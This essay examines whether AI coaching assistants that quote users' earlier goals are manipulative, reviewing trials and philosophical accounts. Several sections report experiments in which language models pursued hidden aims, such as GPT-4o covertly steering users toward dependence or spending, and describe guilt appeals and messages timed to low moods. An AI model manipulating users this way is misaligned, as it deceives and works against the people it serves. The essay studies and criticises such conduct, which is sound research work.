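The accountability result is weaker than it looks, even though its interval excludes zero. The total difference in progress between the coach and the questionnaire was 0.11 points, with an interval from about −0.25 to 0.48, so the analysis offers an explanation for a difference that the trial did not detect. An indirect effect can exist without a clear total effect, for example when another path cancels it out, but the rest of the effect here was only −0.03, so there is little sign of that. Even taken at face value,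 the accountability path would be worth 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. The coach did make a detectable difference compared with no support, but the path through accountability was not significant in that comparison.

The second half of the calculation is the weakest part because the researchers randomised who talked to Leon but could not randomise who felt accountable afterwards. Someone who already means to work hard on her goals may feel more accountable and also make more progress, even if the accountability doesn't cause the progress.

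The same pattern could appear if people who liked the app both felt more accountable and made more progress. After setting their goals, participants said how likely they were to recommend the system to a friend. Across all three groups, this rating correlated at 0.50 with felt accountability and 0.30 with later progress, while felt accountability and progress correlated at only 0.19. Holding the rating constant removes most of the link between accountability and progress, reducing the correlation to (0.19 − 0.50 × 0.30) / √((1 − 0.50²)(1 − 0.30²)), or about 0.05. This may correct too much, because feeling accountable could be one reason people would recommend the coach.

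People also reported their own progress to the app. Someone who feels answerable to a system has a reason to do more, but also to exaggerate how much they have done. Counting job applications or finished courses would help to separate real progress from exaggeration.

Dropout makes the comparison with the questionnaire even less reliable. Of the 89 people who dropped out during the first session, 53 were in the questionnaire group, where the twenty-minute minimum evidently put people off. Those who stayed were probably more patient than average, and patient people may get more done in two weeks. That could hide a real advantage of the coach, and it could distort the gap in felt accountability in either direction. Later dropout was about equal across the groups, but by then they were no longer quite comparable.

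Leon may also have helped in ways unrelated to accountability, for instance by getting people to write much more specific goals. A better test would give everyone the same coach and randomise one feature, such as whether it says it will check in next week. Schimpf and colleagues call for studies of this kind. Until someone runs them, the preprint's evidence does not fully support its title. An AI coach can make people feel somewhat more accountable for a while, but nobody has yet shown that this feeling gets them to act.

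### Appeals that nobody asked for

Leon's designers built it to create some accountability. There is less evidence on whether ordinary chatbots draw on commitment and consistency without being designed for accountability.

Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, gave 20 language models a message from a simulated user who had belonged to one religion all his life, now felt drawn to another, and wanted the model's thoughts. The prompt did not instruct the models to persuade. Each model was tested on every ordered pair of 14 "religions", which included atheism and agnosticism, for a total of 3,640 answers. Another model rated each answer from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement).

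To check the ratings, six people read 28 of the answers and highlighted the passages that had most influenced their own scores. One of the researchers searched those passages for Cialdini's principles of persuasion and found appeals to commitment or consistency in 23 of the 28 answers. Appeals to authority were the next most common, appearing in 17.

The consistency appeals mostly presented the change as a continuation of what the user already believed. Gemini 3.1 Pro told a Hindu drawn to the Bahá'í faith that the move was "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". The commitment appeals mostly suggested small exploratory steps, such as reading a sacred text, attending a service or talking to a religious leader, which the researchers say may gradually increase a person's investment in the new faith. Models also used earlier commitments to slow people down. Claude Sonnet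 4.6 asked a Catholic drawn to Buddhism whether he had explored the contemplative traditions of his own church as thoroughly as its ordinary practice.

Such an appeal appeared in 23 of the 28 answers, but these were not a random sample. The researchers took four answers at each of the seven ratings, so 16 came from the two most discouraging and the two most encouraging ratings, although most models gave such strong answers much less often. If the sample had been random, the result would imply that somewhere between 64% and 92% of all the answers contained such an appeal. The coder also worked from passages that readers had already picked out as influential, and no second person checked the labels.

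The study also defines the tactic broadly enough to include ordinary advice. Almost anyone would suggest that a friend who is thinking of changing religion go to a service first. Going lets the friend find out what he would be joining while it is still easy to turn back, and it would be strange to avoid suggesting it because it is also a small commitment. The study has no human comparison, so it can't show whether the models use the tactic more often than a priest or a relative would.

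The sample of 28 answers shows that several current models make these appeals, both for and against a change the user is considering, without being instructed to persuade. The sample is too small to show how often this happens, and the researchers did not measure whether the appeals swayed anyone.

The DeepMind experiments counted persuasive tactics on a much larger scale but did not include this one. In the public-policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to search Gemini's messages for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 8.8% of messages when Gemini had a hidden goal but no instruction to use the cues, and in 30.3% when it was explicitly instructed to use them. Guilt was among the three most common cues, and some companion apps also use it by reproaching users for saying goodbye.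 A message that only held someone to an earlier statement would not have counted, so the 8.8% does not measure how often that happened.

The answers about religion also aren't a foot-in-the-door attempt, because each conversation had only one question and one answer. A model suggested going to a service but didn't follow up with a larger request. An assistant with a memory and permission to send messages could ask a week later how the service went and whether the user had thought about joining.

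## What would make this kind of influence manipulative?

A friend who asks how the service went is probably just curious. An assistant might send the same question because follow-ups get more people to join, and many people would call that manipulation, even though the man reading it sees the same words. Philosophers have offered several accounts of what makes influence manipulative, and whether Dana's assistant is manipulative depends on which account is used.

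### Four accounts

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of digital tools to sway someone's choices covertly, by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". The plain reminder to Dana seems neither hidden nor aimed at a weakness, since she can see that the assistant is quoting her and can guess why. It would be both if the assistant had inferred from her messages that she gives in when she is tired, and then held the reminder back until eleven at night.

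Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can cost people money, but they think it does deeper harm to autonomy, a person's capacity to run her own life. In their view, a hidden push could wrong Dana even if it got her the qualification.

On Robert Noggle's older account, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), influence can be manipulative even when nothing is hidden. He starts from ideals for a person's inner states: beliefs should follow the evidence, desires should follow the reasons she has, and emotions should fit the situation. Someone manipulates her by trying to make one of these fall short of its ideal. Suppose the assistant's guilt appeal is meant to make Dana feel worse than a month off warrants. On Noggle's account, the appeal is manipulative even though she can see exactly what the assistant is doing.

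Noggle judges influence by the ideals the influencer accepts. A father who sincerely believes that Dana is wronging her family by stopping, and tells her so, isn't manipulating her, even if he is mistaken. This standard is awkward to apply to a language model, because it isn't clear that a model believes anything about how guilty Dana should feel. One could look instead at the designers' instructions or at what they rewarded in training, but then identical messages from two companies might get different verdicts.

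In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), Michael Klenk argues that a manipulator seeks a certain result without choosing the method for its ability to reveal reasons to the other person. The manipulator need not intend harm or hide anything, but doesn't care whether the other person sees why she should do what he wants. On this account, a company manipulates its users if it tests twenty reminders and keeps the one that prevents the most missed study sessions, whatever the reminder's content.

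Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, proposes in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) that influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. The reminder that ends "Do you still want me to clear the month?" returns the decision to Dana. Asking her to keep just twenty minutes on Tuesday gives her less to think about, because it is so easy to say yes to. Sunstein's account allows for degrees, which seems right, but applying it depends on how much engagement counts as sufficient, and he admits that this is open to argument.

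Legal definitions tend to be narrower than any of these. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

### Where the accounts disagree

Suppose the company that tested twenty reminders found that the plain one worked best. It contains Dana's January sentence, the June date, and a question about whether she still wants the month cleared. Nothing in the message is false or concealed, it produces no unfitting emotion, and it invites her to think. Susser and colleagues, Noggle, and Sunstein would probably all say it isn't manipulative. On Klenk's account it is, because the company chose it only for its results and would have chosen a misleading message if that had worked better.

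Klenk's account works better as a judgment on how the company chooses messages than on this particular message. The reminder is accurate and Dana may be glad to get it, so it seems odd to say that it manipulated her. But it gives her a reason only by luck, and the next round of testing may favour a message that doesn't. A human coach has to choose what to say each time, so judgments of the method and the message seldom differ. With an assistant, a company may settle the method once and then apply it to millions of conversations, so it makes sense to judge the method separately.

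In the opposite case, the message is true but the timing is bad. One Friday night, Dana writes that she made a mistake at work and feels useless. The assistant replies that she has missed nine of her last twelve study evenings, which is true. It could have waited until Sunday morning, but it tells her now because people in a low mood give in more easily.

Susser and colleagues have the clearest objection to this. Their longer article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), opens with a similar case, in which journalists found that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". An advert can be truthful and still reach a teenager at such a moment. Dana can see the number of missed evenings but not why that number arrived on Friday.

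On the other accounts, the Friday message is manipulative only under further conditions. For Noggle, it depends on whether the assistant aims to make her feel worse than nine missed evenings warrant. If she is usually too cheerful about her progress and a bad day lets her see it accurately, his account gives no obvious reason to object. For Sunstein, it depends on whether she can still think the matter through on a night like that. Klenk would object if the time was chosen because she is weak then, but not if it was chosen because she takes in facts better then.

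The accounts disagree again about guilt appeals. A guilt appeal works openly, so on a straightforward reading of Susser and colleagues it isn't manipulation, though it may be wrong for some other reason. That looks like a gap in their account, because people can recognize a guilt appeal, such as a parent sighing "no, you go, I'll be fine," and still give in to it.

None of the four accounts settles whether Dana's January wishes or her March ones should count for more. Benjamin Lang calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. Even a reminder that isn't manipulative can encourage her to pursue a goal she was right to drop.

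### Could the assistant say what it is doing?

A popular rule of thumb that avoids much of this difficulty is that influence is acceptable if the influencer could tell the person about it without spoiling the effect. The rule closely resembles the publicity principle, which bars a government from adopting policies that it couldn't defend to its own citizens. Richard Thaler and Sunstein borrowed that principle from the philosopher John Rawls in *Nudge* (2008).

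The rule works well for the Friday message, which would fail if the AI added, "I'm telling you this tonight because you feel useless and will be easier to persuade." The plain reminder would still work just as well if the AI explained, "I'm quoting your January message because you asked me to help you finish by June."

But the rule also permits the deliberate guilt appeal, provided Dana still feels guilty after learning what the assistant is doing and why. Suppose the assistant writes: "I'm going to mention your mother, because guilt gets you back to your desk. She gave up her weekends to look after your son so that you could study, and now you want a month off." Dana may be furious, but she may also feel just as guilty as she would have without the explanation. Her guilt depends on whether she thinks the charge is fair, and knowing the assistant's motive doesn't make it unfair.

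George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) gave people a form about end-of-life care with one option already selected. The preselection influenced their choices even when they were told it might. Defaults are not guilt appeals, and a preselected option may be harmless, but the result shows that an influence can still work after people learn about it. Surviving disclosure therefore can't be enough to make an influence acceptable.

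The rule also condemns some influence that seems fine. Suppose someone trying to quit smoking messages a chatbot about a craving, and it distracts her by asking about her holiday plans. Explaining the purpose of the question would remind her of cigarettes and defeat the distraction. Yet she would hardly feel wronged to learn the purpose afterwards, particularly if she had asked for distraction when she set the chatbot up. The rule could be changed to allow disclosure in advance, but then her agreement would make the influence acceptable, rather than the fact that it still works once disclosed.

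A company can also pass the test easily by choosing its words. "We send reminders when they are most useful" and "we send reminders when you are least likely to say no" could describe the same software, but disclosing the first would not make the reminders less effective. The test is useful only if the company also has to disclose why it chose those moments and who benefits.

A better question is whether Dana would still want the assistant to do it if she were told all of that. This is harder to answer than whether the method would still work, and companies can't answer it for her by testing engagement. But it handles both counterexamples, since the smoker would probably still want the holiday question and Dana would probably not want the line about her mother.

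### Endorsement and felt pressure

Suppose Dana keeps her Tuesday evening commitment after all. Her calendar won't show whether she kept it because the reminder brought back how much she wants to be a nurse or because she couldn't face telling the assistant no.

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began developing in the 1970s, is largely about this difference. In the theory, people act autonomously when they enjoy what they are doing or when it fits their own values. Their motivation is controlled when they act for a reward, for approval, or to avoid punishment or guilt. This pressure can also come from within. Deci and Ryan use the term "introjection" for taking in a demand without making it one's own, as when someone studies to avoid feeling like a failure. Much consistency pressure could be of this kind. Dana could act on the thought "I said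 I would, so I'd be a hypocrite not to" without wanting the qualification at all.

Researchers can roughly measure whether people endorse a goal by asking how much they agree with reasons such as "because it matters to me" and "because I would feel ashamed if I didn't". They have found that people whose reasons are more autonomous, like the first, are more likely to change their health habits and keep to the change. So even a company that cares only about results has some reason to care about endorsement, at least if it measures results over a year rather than a week.

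In the Cambridge trial, the career coach Leon raised felt accountability but not self-concordance, which is close to what Deci and Ryan mean by autonomous motivation. A person can welcome being answerable for something she already wants to do, so this isn't necessarily bad. But in light of their theory, the result suggests that an assistant can add pressure without strengthening a person's endorsement of her goal, and researchers who measure only progress will miss this.

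Digital media can satisfy or frustrate people's need for autonomy, with different effects on their well-being, according to *What Constitutes Experiences of Autonomy in Digital Technology Use* (2026), a review of a very broad literature.

Felt pressure can't define manipulation, though, because well-hidden influence feels like one's own idea. If the assistant steered Dana expertly, she would report that she acted freely. Even open wording can increase both compliance and the feeling of freedom, as when a persuader adds that the other person is free to refuse. People also sometimes want pressure. Someone who keeps acting against her own better judgment may fully endorse a goal and still ask to be pushed toward it. The theory is most useful for catching open pressure that Susser and colleagues' definition misses, such as the guilt appeal.

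In *Autonomy-supporting chatbots*, Basar, Balaji and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of autonomy to software for changing behaviour and endorse what they call volitional behaviour change, meaning change that the person chooses for herself. In Radboud University's *How a chatbot can give (ethical) advice on how to quit smoking*, lead author Erkan Basar described how a chatbot might support such change. His chatbots, like the Stanford exercise coach Bloom, borrow from motivational interviewing. They follow strategies set by experts and ask a smoker why she might want to stop.

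An assistant built this way might answer Dana's request with "I can do that. How are you feeling about the course?" She can say that she is exhausted, or that she has lost interest in nursing, which the assistant hasn't made harder to say by first repeating what she said in January. She can also ignore the question and still get the month she asked for.

An assistant can steer people even when it draws out only their own reasons. Motivational interviewing usually favours change, because counsellors ask people to say more about their reasons for changing than about their reasons for staying put. Suppose Dana mentions that she disliked her placement but loved one of the patients, and the assistant asks only about the patient. The reasons she then gives will be her own, but the assistant will have chosen which ones she dwells on, and she may feel bound by them because she has just said them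 aloud. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who developed the method, have warned counsellors against using it to steer clients when they have a personal stake in the result that may conflict with the client's interests. A company has such a stake if it earns more when Dana keeps studying.

The smoker's case is easier than Dana's because smoking is clearly harmful and most people who consult a stop-smoking chatbot have already decided they want to quit. When Dana asks for a month off, it isn't clear whether the assistant should try to influence the decision, or in which direction.

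### A hidden aim, for good or ill

Most of this argument is about how influence affects a person's autonomy. Experiments can't measure that directly, but they can measure whether hidden aims change what people believe. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 adults in Britain and the United States discuss an everyday question with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants picked a topic such as money, health or relationships. Before and after a conversation of five to ten turns, they rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed a statement connected with the hidden aim.

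Four of the six groups talked to a model with instructions to steer them towards a secret aim without being noticed. The aim was harmful for two of these groups, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot or getting her to spend more. It was prosocial for the other two, such as encouraging her to seek support offline or pointing out cheaper options. One group of each kind talked to a model that also had a profile of the participant's values, personality and circumstances. The remaining two groups talked to a neutral assistant, one with the profile and one without. On every turn, the models with a secret aim could use one of three randomly drawn tactics or none. The possible tactics included guilt and the foot-in-the-door technique, but the researchers didn't report the effect of either separately.

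When the aim was harmful, beliefs moved towards it by about 10 points on average (9.7 without the profile and 10.4 with it). When the aim was prosocial, they moved by −2.8 points without the profile and −0.4 with it, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between harmful and prosocial aims was 11 to 12 points, about half a standard deviation, and was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

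The difference from neutral assistants may be weaker than reported. Shen and colleagues give an average shift of 5.8 points across all four hidden-aim groups and 1.4 points across the two neutral ones, a small but significant difference (d = 0.20). But the four groups were about equal in size, and the mean of their separate averages is about 4.2 points, not 5.8. That would reduce the difference from the neutral groups to 2.8 points, just short of significance (p ≈ 0.06). The average shift in the harmful groups alone still exceeds that in the neutral groups by more than 8 points.

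The researchers suggest that the hidden aim made no difference on average for the prosocial statements because many people already agreed with them or had no strong view, which left the model little room to move them, whereas people might at first resist the harmful statements. This explanation is probably right, and comparing people who started from the same rating would help to test it. Without that comparison, the results don't show that people can be tricked into bad ideas but not good ones, or that a hidden aim is harmless when it is benevolent.

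Dana's case also shows that the study's labels of harmful and prosocial may not fit a particular person. One of the harmful aims was productivity over well-being, where the model made overwork seem normal. Its prosocial counterpart encouraged rest and self-compassion. An assistant that secretly nudged Dana towards taking her month off would therefore count as prosocial, even though it would be working against her if she is tired but would be dismayed to miss June.

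The personal profile made no significant difference (p = 0.35), but the model had instructions never to mention that it had the profile. It could tailor an argument to a conscientious person but couldn't write "in January you told me". The experiment therefore tested tailoring rather than consistency pressure, which limits how much it can reassure us about assistants that know a lot about their users. It also covered only one session and measured beliefs rather than actions. A smaller repeat with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found almost the same average size of change, but that average pooled changes in both directions, and the 115 participants were too few to check the contrast between harmful and prosocial aims.

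### Should an AI meet a stricter standard than a human coach?

A human coach could do nearly everything described so far. She could keep notes of what Dana said in January, choose when to bring it up, or mention Dana's mother. Anything that would be wrong for the coach to do is also wrong for software. It is harder to decide whether software should also have to avoid things we let the coach do.

An assistant's memory is one reason this kind of influence might be manipulative. People can often change their minds without anyone noticing, partly because their friends forget what they said. An assistant that stores every conversation takes this away, and it can quote Dana's exact words, with the date, when she would find them hardest to contradict. A human coach who takes good notes could do nearly the same, but few coaches also know what she asked for at two in the morning. Perfect recall could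 also protect her. A coach may misremember her goal in a way that suits him, whereas a stored record would include the doubts she expressed in February, though this helps her only if the assistant quotes those too.

Persistence may be a bigger difference between human and AI coaches. A human coach who asks Dana for the fifth time risks annoying her and looking foolish, and has other clients to see. These constraints limit how hard people push each other. The only one that applies to software is the chance that she leaves, so someone has to deliberately limit how hard it pushes.

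A company's financial interest can also make this kind of influence manipulative. Basar advises against using general-purpose models to change health behaviour, partly because AI companies design them to keep users engaged. Human coaches who charge by the session may also be slow to tell a client that she is finished, but a company can measure which phrases keep people using its product and then use them with everyone. The New York Times reported in 2017 that when drivers tried to log off, Uber showed them how close they were to an earnings target that its software had picked. The message looked like goal support, but Uber gained if the driver stayed on the road. Susser and colleagues count Uber's influence on its drivers among their troubling cases.

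Scale makes mistakes more harmful, but it is a weaker argument for a stricter rule than people often suppose. A reply that would be acceptable from a coach to one client doesn't wrong anyone when it is sent to a million people. But a bad default in an assistant affects all its users at once, while a coach's bad habit affects only her own clients. That is a good reason to test software before release, in a way nobody would demand of each new coach, and to withdraw a tactic on weaker evidence of harm.

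*Autonomy-Respectful E-Coaching Systems*, a philosophy dissertation on software coaches, argues that users may also become complacent and stop weighing the coach's suggestions against their own goals, plans and values. Dana might start by asking the assistant to keep her evenings free for studying and end up letting it decide what to use them for. People defer to human coaches too, but they usually spend only an hour a week with them.

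Dana can, however, switch the assistant off. She can do this without worrying about its feelings or explaining herself, which would be harder with a human coach she had known for a year. Being able to leave protects her well against open pressure but poorly against hidden influence, because she has no reason to leave if she doesn't know it is happening. Leaving also becomes harder as the assistant takes over her calendar and email.

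Software is also easier to inspect than a human coach. An assistant's conversations can be stored and searched, while most of a coach's go unrecorded, and researchers can run the same request a thousand times with one detail changed. It is less certain how much an inspector could learn. Two trained readers in Shen and colleagues' study agreed on which tactic the model had used in only 55% of 98 turns. They agreed much better on how strongly it was pursuing a hidden aim, though this was based on just 17 conversations. The results of earlier systems for detecting manipulation in text did not correlate well with how far people's beliefs had moved. Predictions made by language models from the transcripts did better, with correlations of about 0.4. That might be enough to identify a harmful policy, but not to show what had happened to one user. Outsiders also need the company's permission, or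 a law granting access, to see the records.

The most serious objection to a stricter rule is that it could deny people help they want. Basar gives the example of a craving at midnight, when no counsellor is available. He doesn't want chatbots to replace counsellors, but he thinks they can help someone get through such a moment. Radboud University's *Responsible and Healthy Conversations with Engaging Chatbots* (2025), a summary of his dissertation, reports that chatbots can give consistent support for healthier behaviour, but that generative models need human oversight. A rule that stopped an assistant from ever quoting a user's earlier goal, on the grounds that this exerts pressure, would take away one of the main things people ask it for, and would most harm those who can't afford a human coach.

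The arguments for strictness support limits on particular things rather than a rule like that: how often the assistant may ask again after Dana says no, whether it may time a message to a bad mood, and whether it must say who gains if she keeps studying. The arguments also apply to people. A call-centre coach who reads from a tested script, sees Dana's whole history on the screen and earns a bonus for every customer who stays has most of the same features as the assistant, so the coach should have to meet most of the same standard.

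## May an assistant remind a user of a goal they stated earlier?

Of the four replies Dana might get, the plain reminder seems the most harmless. It still needs some justification, because she asked the assistant to clear her calendar and it quoted her earlier goal instead. The usual justification, which researchers have tested many times, is that reminders help people do what they meant to do.

### What reminders do

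In *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016) combined the results of 138 experiments on 19,951 people. Each experiment randomly assigned some people to a programme that prompted them to check their progress towards a goal, for instance by weighing themselves daily or wearing a pedometer. The comparison groups checked less, or not at all. The programmes greatly increased checking (d = 1.98) and modestly increased success with the goal (d = 0.40, 95% interval 0.32 to 0.48). If results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from a programme would do better than one from a comparison group about 61% of the time.

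The true effect is probably smaller. Small studies with disappointing results seemed to be missing from the literature, and a standard correction for this lowered the estimate to 0.19, or about 55% of the time. The researchers think this correction is too large, because the method can underestimate an effect when results vary as widely as these did. In the 70 studies with at least 35 people in each group, the effect was 0.33.

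People did better when they checked their progress in public (0.55) or reported it to someone (0.47) than when they kept it to themselves (0.19). It isn't clear which of these an app resembles. People who tracked a behaviour changed it (0.79) but did not reliably get the result they wanted from it (0.14), so reminding Dana about her study evenings might lead her to study more often without earning the qualification. These comparisons are between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways too. Checking can also backfire. In one study that Harkin and colleagues cite, people who used a meter to track their exposure to ultraviolet light spent longer in the sun than people without one, and burned more.

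Dana's assistant reminds her of what she wanted, rather than telling her how far she has got as a pedometer would. The closest evidence on such reminders comes from banks. In *Getting to the Top of Mind*, Karlan, McConnell and colleagues (2010) worked with one bank each in Bolivia, Peru and the Philippines, whose customers had just opened accounts to save towards a goal. Randomly chosen customers got a monthly text message or letter. According to NBER's *Do Reminders Increase Saving?*, they saved 6% more than the others and were 3 percentage points more likely to reach their goal. *Featured Solution*, a brief for banks from Innovations for Poverty Action, puts the success rate without reminders at 55%. So out of every hundred customers who got reminders, about 55 would have reached their goal anyway, 3 reached it because of the reminders, and 42 still missed it.

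Karlan and colleagues attribute the gain to limited attention. People remember everyday spending but forget large, irregular expenses such as school fees, so they save too little until a message reminds them. If that is right, a reminder can work without consistency pressure, because it brings back something the person already thought important. In the 2010 version of *Getting to the Top of Mind*, messages that named the customer's goal were twice as effective as messages that did not. The 2016 journal version makes the narrower claim that messages naming both the goal and a financial incentive worked particularly well. But a message that names the goal also repeats what the customer told the bank, so it could work through consistency as well as attention. Innovations for Poverty Action mentions a study of loan repayment in which texts worked only when they included the loan officer's name,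 which looks more like the effect of a felt obligation to the officer than of a reminder.

The customers had all chosen to save, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether the reminders left the customers better off. Someone who puts more into one account may borrow more elsewhere or go without something she needs.

Reminders can also annoy people, which is easy to miss because most people who dislike a message just delete it. Damgaard and Gravert (2016), in *The hidden costs of nudging*, measured this by counting how many people left a mailing list. A Danish charity emailed 17,391 past donors to ask for money, and a week later it emailed half of them again if they hadn't responded. The second email raised the share who gave from 0.35% to 0.53%, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066). It also raised the share who unsubscribed from 2.14% to 3.67%, a difference very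 unlikely to be due to chance. The reminder brought in 16 more donors and lost 132 more subscribers, about eight for each extra donor. Some of them may have left only because the second email gave them another unsubscribe button.

In a second experiment, the charity told some donors that it would send only one email in the next three months. Unsubscribing fell from 0.49% to 0.30% and giving did not change, so people seem to have been reacting to the emails they expected as well as the one they had received. Damgaard and Gravert fitted a model to the results and estimated that each message cost its recipient about $2.35 in annoyance, guilt and wasted time. The exact figure depends on assumptions, such as how far ahead people plan when deciding whether to stay on a list. In the version published in 2018, they concluded that leaving out such costs overstates the benefit to donors by a factor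 of ten.

Fundraising emails serve the charity's goal, whereas a coaching reminder is supposed to serve the user's. That difference disappears once the user has given up the goal. If someone no longer wants to learn Spanish, a reminder to practise it is about as unwelcome as a second request for money.

### The Anchoring Problem

Suppose the assistant sends the plain reminder and Dana replies, "I don't really see myself as a nurse." The assistant now has two statements from Dana and has to decide which to work from.

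Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, discusses AI advisers that help people live by their own values instead of a doctrine the designers built in. He imagines an adviser that models both who its user is and who she hopes to be, and always gives advice aimed at narrowing the gap. But people's hopes for themselves change, and are often vague, romantic or contradictory. This creates the Anchoring Problem, a choice between two approaches. The adviser can "drop anchor" and keep to the values the user started with, but this fails her when she really has changed. If it "chases the horizon" instead, it adopts whatever she says she wants today, and a wish she voices on one bad evening can replace a plan she has had for years.

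He sees three possible explanations when a user disowns a goal. The first is that the record is wrong, perhaps because Dana's employer wanted her to qualify and the assistant stored this as her own wish. The second is that the record was right in January but Dana has changed since, perhaps during her hospital placement. The third is that she still wants to be a nurse but is giving way to temptation, and finds it easier to say she never cared than to admit she is falling short.

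Lang thinks an assistant can usually tell an inaccurate record of a user's goal from a real change in the goal, if the user is sincere and knows her own mind. "I never wanted that" suggests the record is wrong, while "I don't want that any more" suggests the goal has changed. Giving in to temptation is harder to detect, because a user who is doing so says the same things.

To explain that case, Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, whose book *Aspiration* (2018) is about how people come to value things they don't yet value. Callard distinguishes two kinds of conflict. A visitor with one free day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but she can value both, and thinking it over will help her choose. An aspiring vegetarian who loves meat has a deeper conflict. The taste of meat is no reason at all to eat it when she sees things the way she thinks she should, but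 an excellent reason when she sees them the other way. As with the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, she can't see both at once, and more deliberation won't settle which way of seeing is better. On this view, akrasia is acting on the outlook one doesn't endorse.

Callard's aspirant is trying to acquire a value that she can't yet fully appreciate, like someone who takes a music course in the hope of coming to love music. Some of her reasons will make full sense only to the person she hopes to become, so she needs help from others. Dana may be in this position, since in January she could hardly have known what nursing was like. Her doubts in March might be part of learning to value the work, in which case a reminder could help her through them. But the placement might also have been her first good look at the job, and she may have disliked what she saw.

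Lang concludes that an assistant should normally side with the outlook the user endorses on reflection, but not always, because the other outlook is sometimes better. His example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that helping him is wrong and feeling guilty about it. An assistant that reminded Huck of his principles at that moment would have stated them accurately, but could have pushed him toward the worse choice.

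### Who has to give reasons?

Lang's remedy is "co-reasoning", a continuing conversation in which user and assistant give each other reasons. The assistant contributes patterns it has noticed over months, and the user contributes what she knows about herself and what happens outside the chat. If the assistant doubts what she says, it has to explain why. In Lang's example, a user is told to give away her spare wealth and then finds utilitarianism too demanding. The assistant asks whether she used to believe in it, what she was thinking and feeling when she got the advice, and whether she has ever risen to a demand that seemed excessive at first. Then it decides whether to revise its picture of her.

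The assistant refuses to change its picture of the user until she gives it a reason, but it doesn't veto anything. Lang would let it hold her to a higher burden of proof if a change is "abrupt, significant, and under-motivated".

This seems to put the burden on the wrong person. Dana doesn't need her assistant's permission to change her mind. Lang says she has to justify only her claim that her values have changed, not the new values themselves, but he admits that explaining the change can easily turn into defending the values. She shouldn't have to do either to get her own evenings back. The assistant also knows much less than she does, since, as Lang points out, it can't see her life and has to rely on what she tells it. That is usually a reason for the less informed party to defer.

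How abruptly a user drops a goal is weak evidence of whether they have changed their mind or are making an excuse. People leave jobs and marriages in an afternoon after years of doubt, and an excuse can develop slowly. The ability to justify a change also depends on education, confidence and sleep. A barrister could easily satisfy the assistant, but someone who has just finished a twelve-hour shift might stop arguing and keep giving up her evenings to the goal, even if she was right to drop it.

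Lang's use of Callard makes the demand for reasons even more awkward. If deliberation can't resolve a conflict between two outlooks, a person who has settled on one may have no argument for it. Lang accepts that people sometimes can't explain their changes of heart. When they can't, he wants the assistant to keep its existing picture of the person until it learns more, which means it defaults to the old goal in a tie.

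The assistant may also create the evidence it relies on. Lang suggests treating cognitive dissonance, or a feeling of having betrayed oneself, as a sign of akrasia, though not as proof. But a reminder can produce those same feelings. If the assistant quotes Dana's January message and she becomes uncomfortable, her discomfort is very weak evidence that she still wants to be a nurse, because the quotation itself may have caused it.

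Lang recognises that an assistant that tries to describe a user's values may end up shaping them, a related danger he calls the interference problem. People often give machines more authority than they deserve, so if the assistant tells Dana that she is a committed student going through a weak patch, she may believe it and act accordingly. Lang thinks the risk is greatest for people who are isolated or impressionable, or who consult the assistant constantly.

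He first replies that there is hardly ever a neutral way to convey information and that an adviser with no influence would be useless, so what matters is how it influences people. He would also let users choose how forceful their assistant is, with a cautious style as the default for anyone without a clear preference. In that style, the assistant would use only written messages and state facts with as little slant as possible. Finally, he notes that advertisers, politicians, friends and relatives influence our values all the time, whereas an assistant at least works from the user's own commitments and with her consent.

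The reply about a cautious default is the best of the three, but it concedes a lot, because an assistant that only states the facts would hardly cross-examine Dana about whether her change of mind was genuine. The comparison with advertisers gives Lang's case less support. The fact that advertisers already influence users doesn't justify adding more influence, and the claim that an assistant works from the user's own commitments assumes that the January commitment is still Dana's, which is the question at issue.

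Still, co-reasoning is partly right. If Dana told a good friend that she was giving up nursing, the friend would ask what had happened and might mention how keen she was in January, but the friend's support wouldn't depend on how good her answer was. An assistant could do the same. It would need a reason to bring up an old goal, would ask about the change at most once, and would then act on what Dana says, even if her reason is poor or she gives none.

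### The Russian nobleman and the tired student

Some people would object that this abandons the person who set the goal. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of the man who asks for her consent as someone else.

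In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks we can understand why the man's wife might feel that he can't release her from her promise, because she made it to the young man he used to be. If she is right, an old goal may have an authority that the person's present wishes don't cancel.

The story is persuasive largely because most readers prefer the young man's ideals. Suppose he had been a callous young landlord who made his wife promise never to let him treat the peasants more kindly, and he had grown kinder by forty. Few people would think she should hold him to his earlier values. Values aren't better because someone held them earlier, and people do learn things as they age. The Russian's choice also affects the peasants, while Dana's mostly affects her own life.

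In Parfit's case, the Russian asked his wife for a veto, which is much more than a reminder. If he had only asked her to read his old letter aloud once before he signed anything, almost nobody would object, perhaps not even his middle-aged self. So the case is more relevant to assistants that can refuse a user's request than to assistants that can only quote an earlier one.

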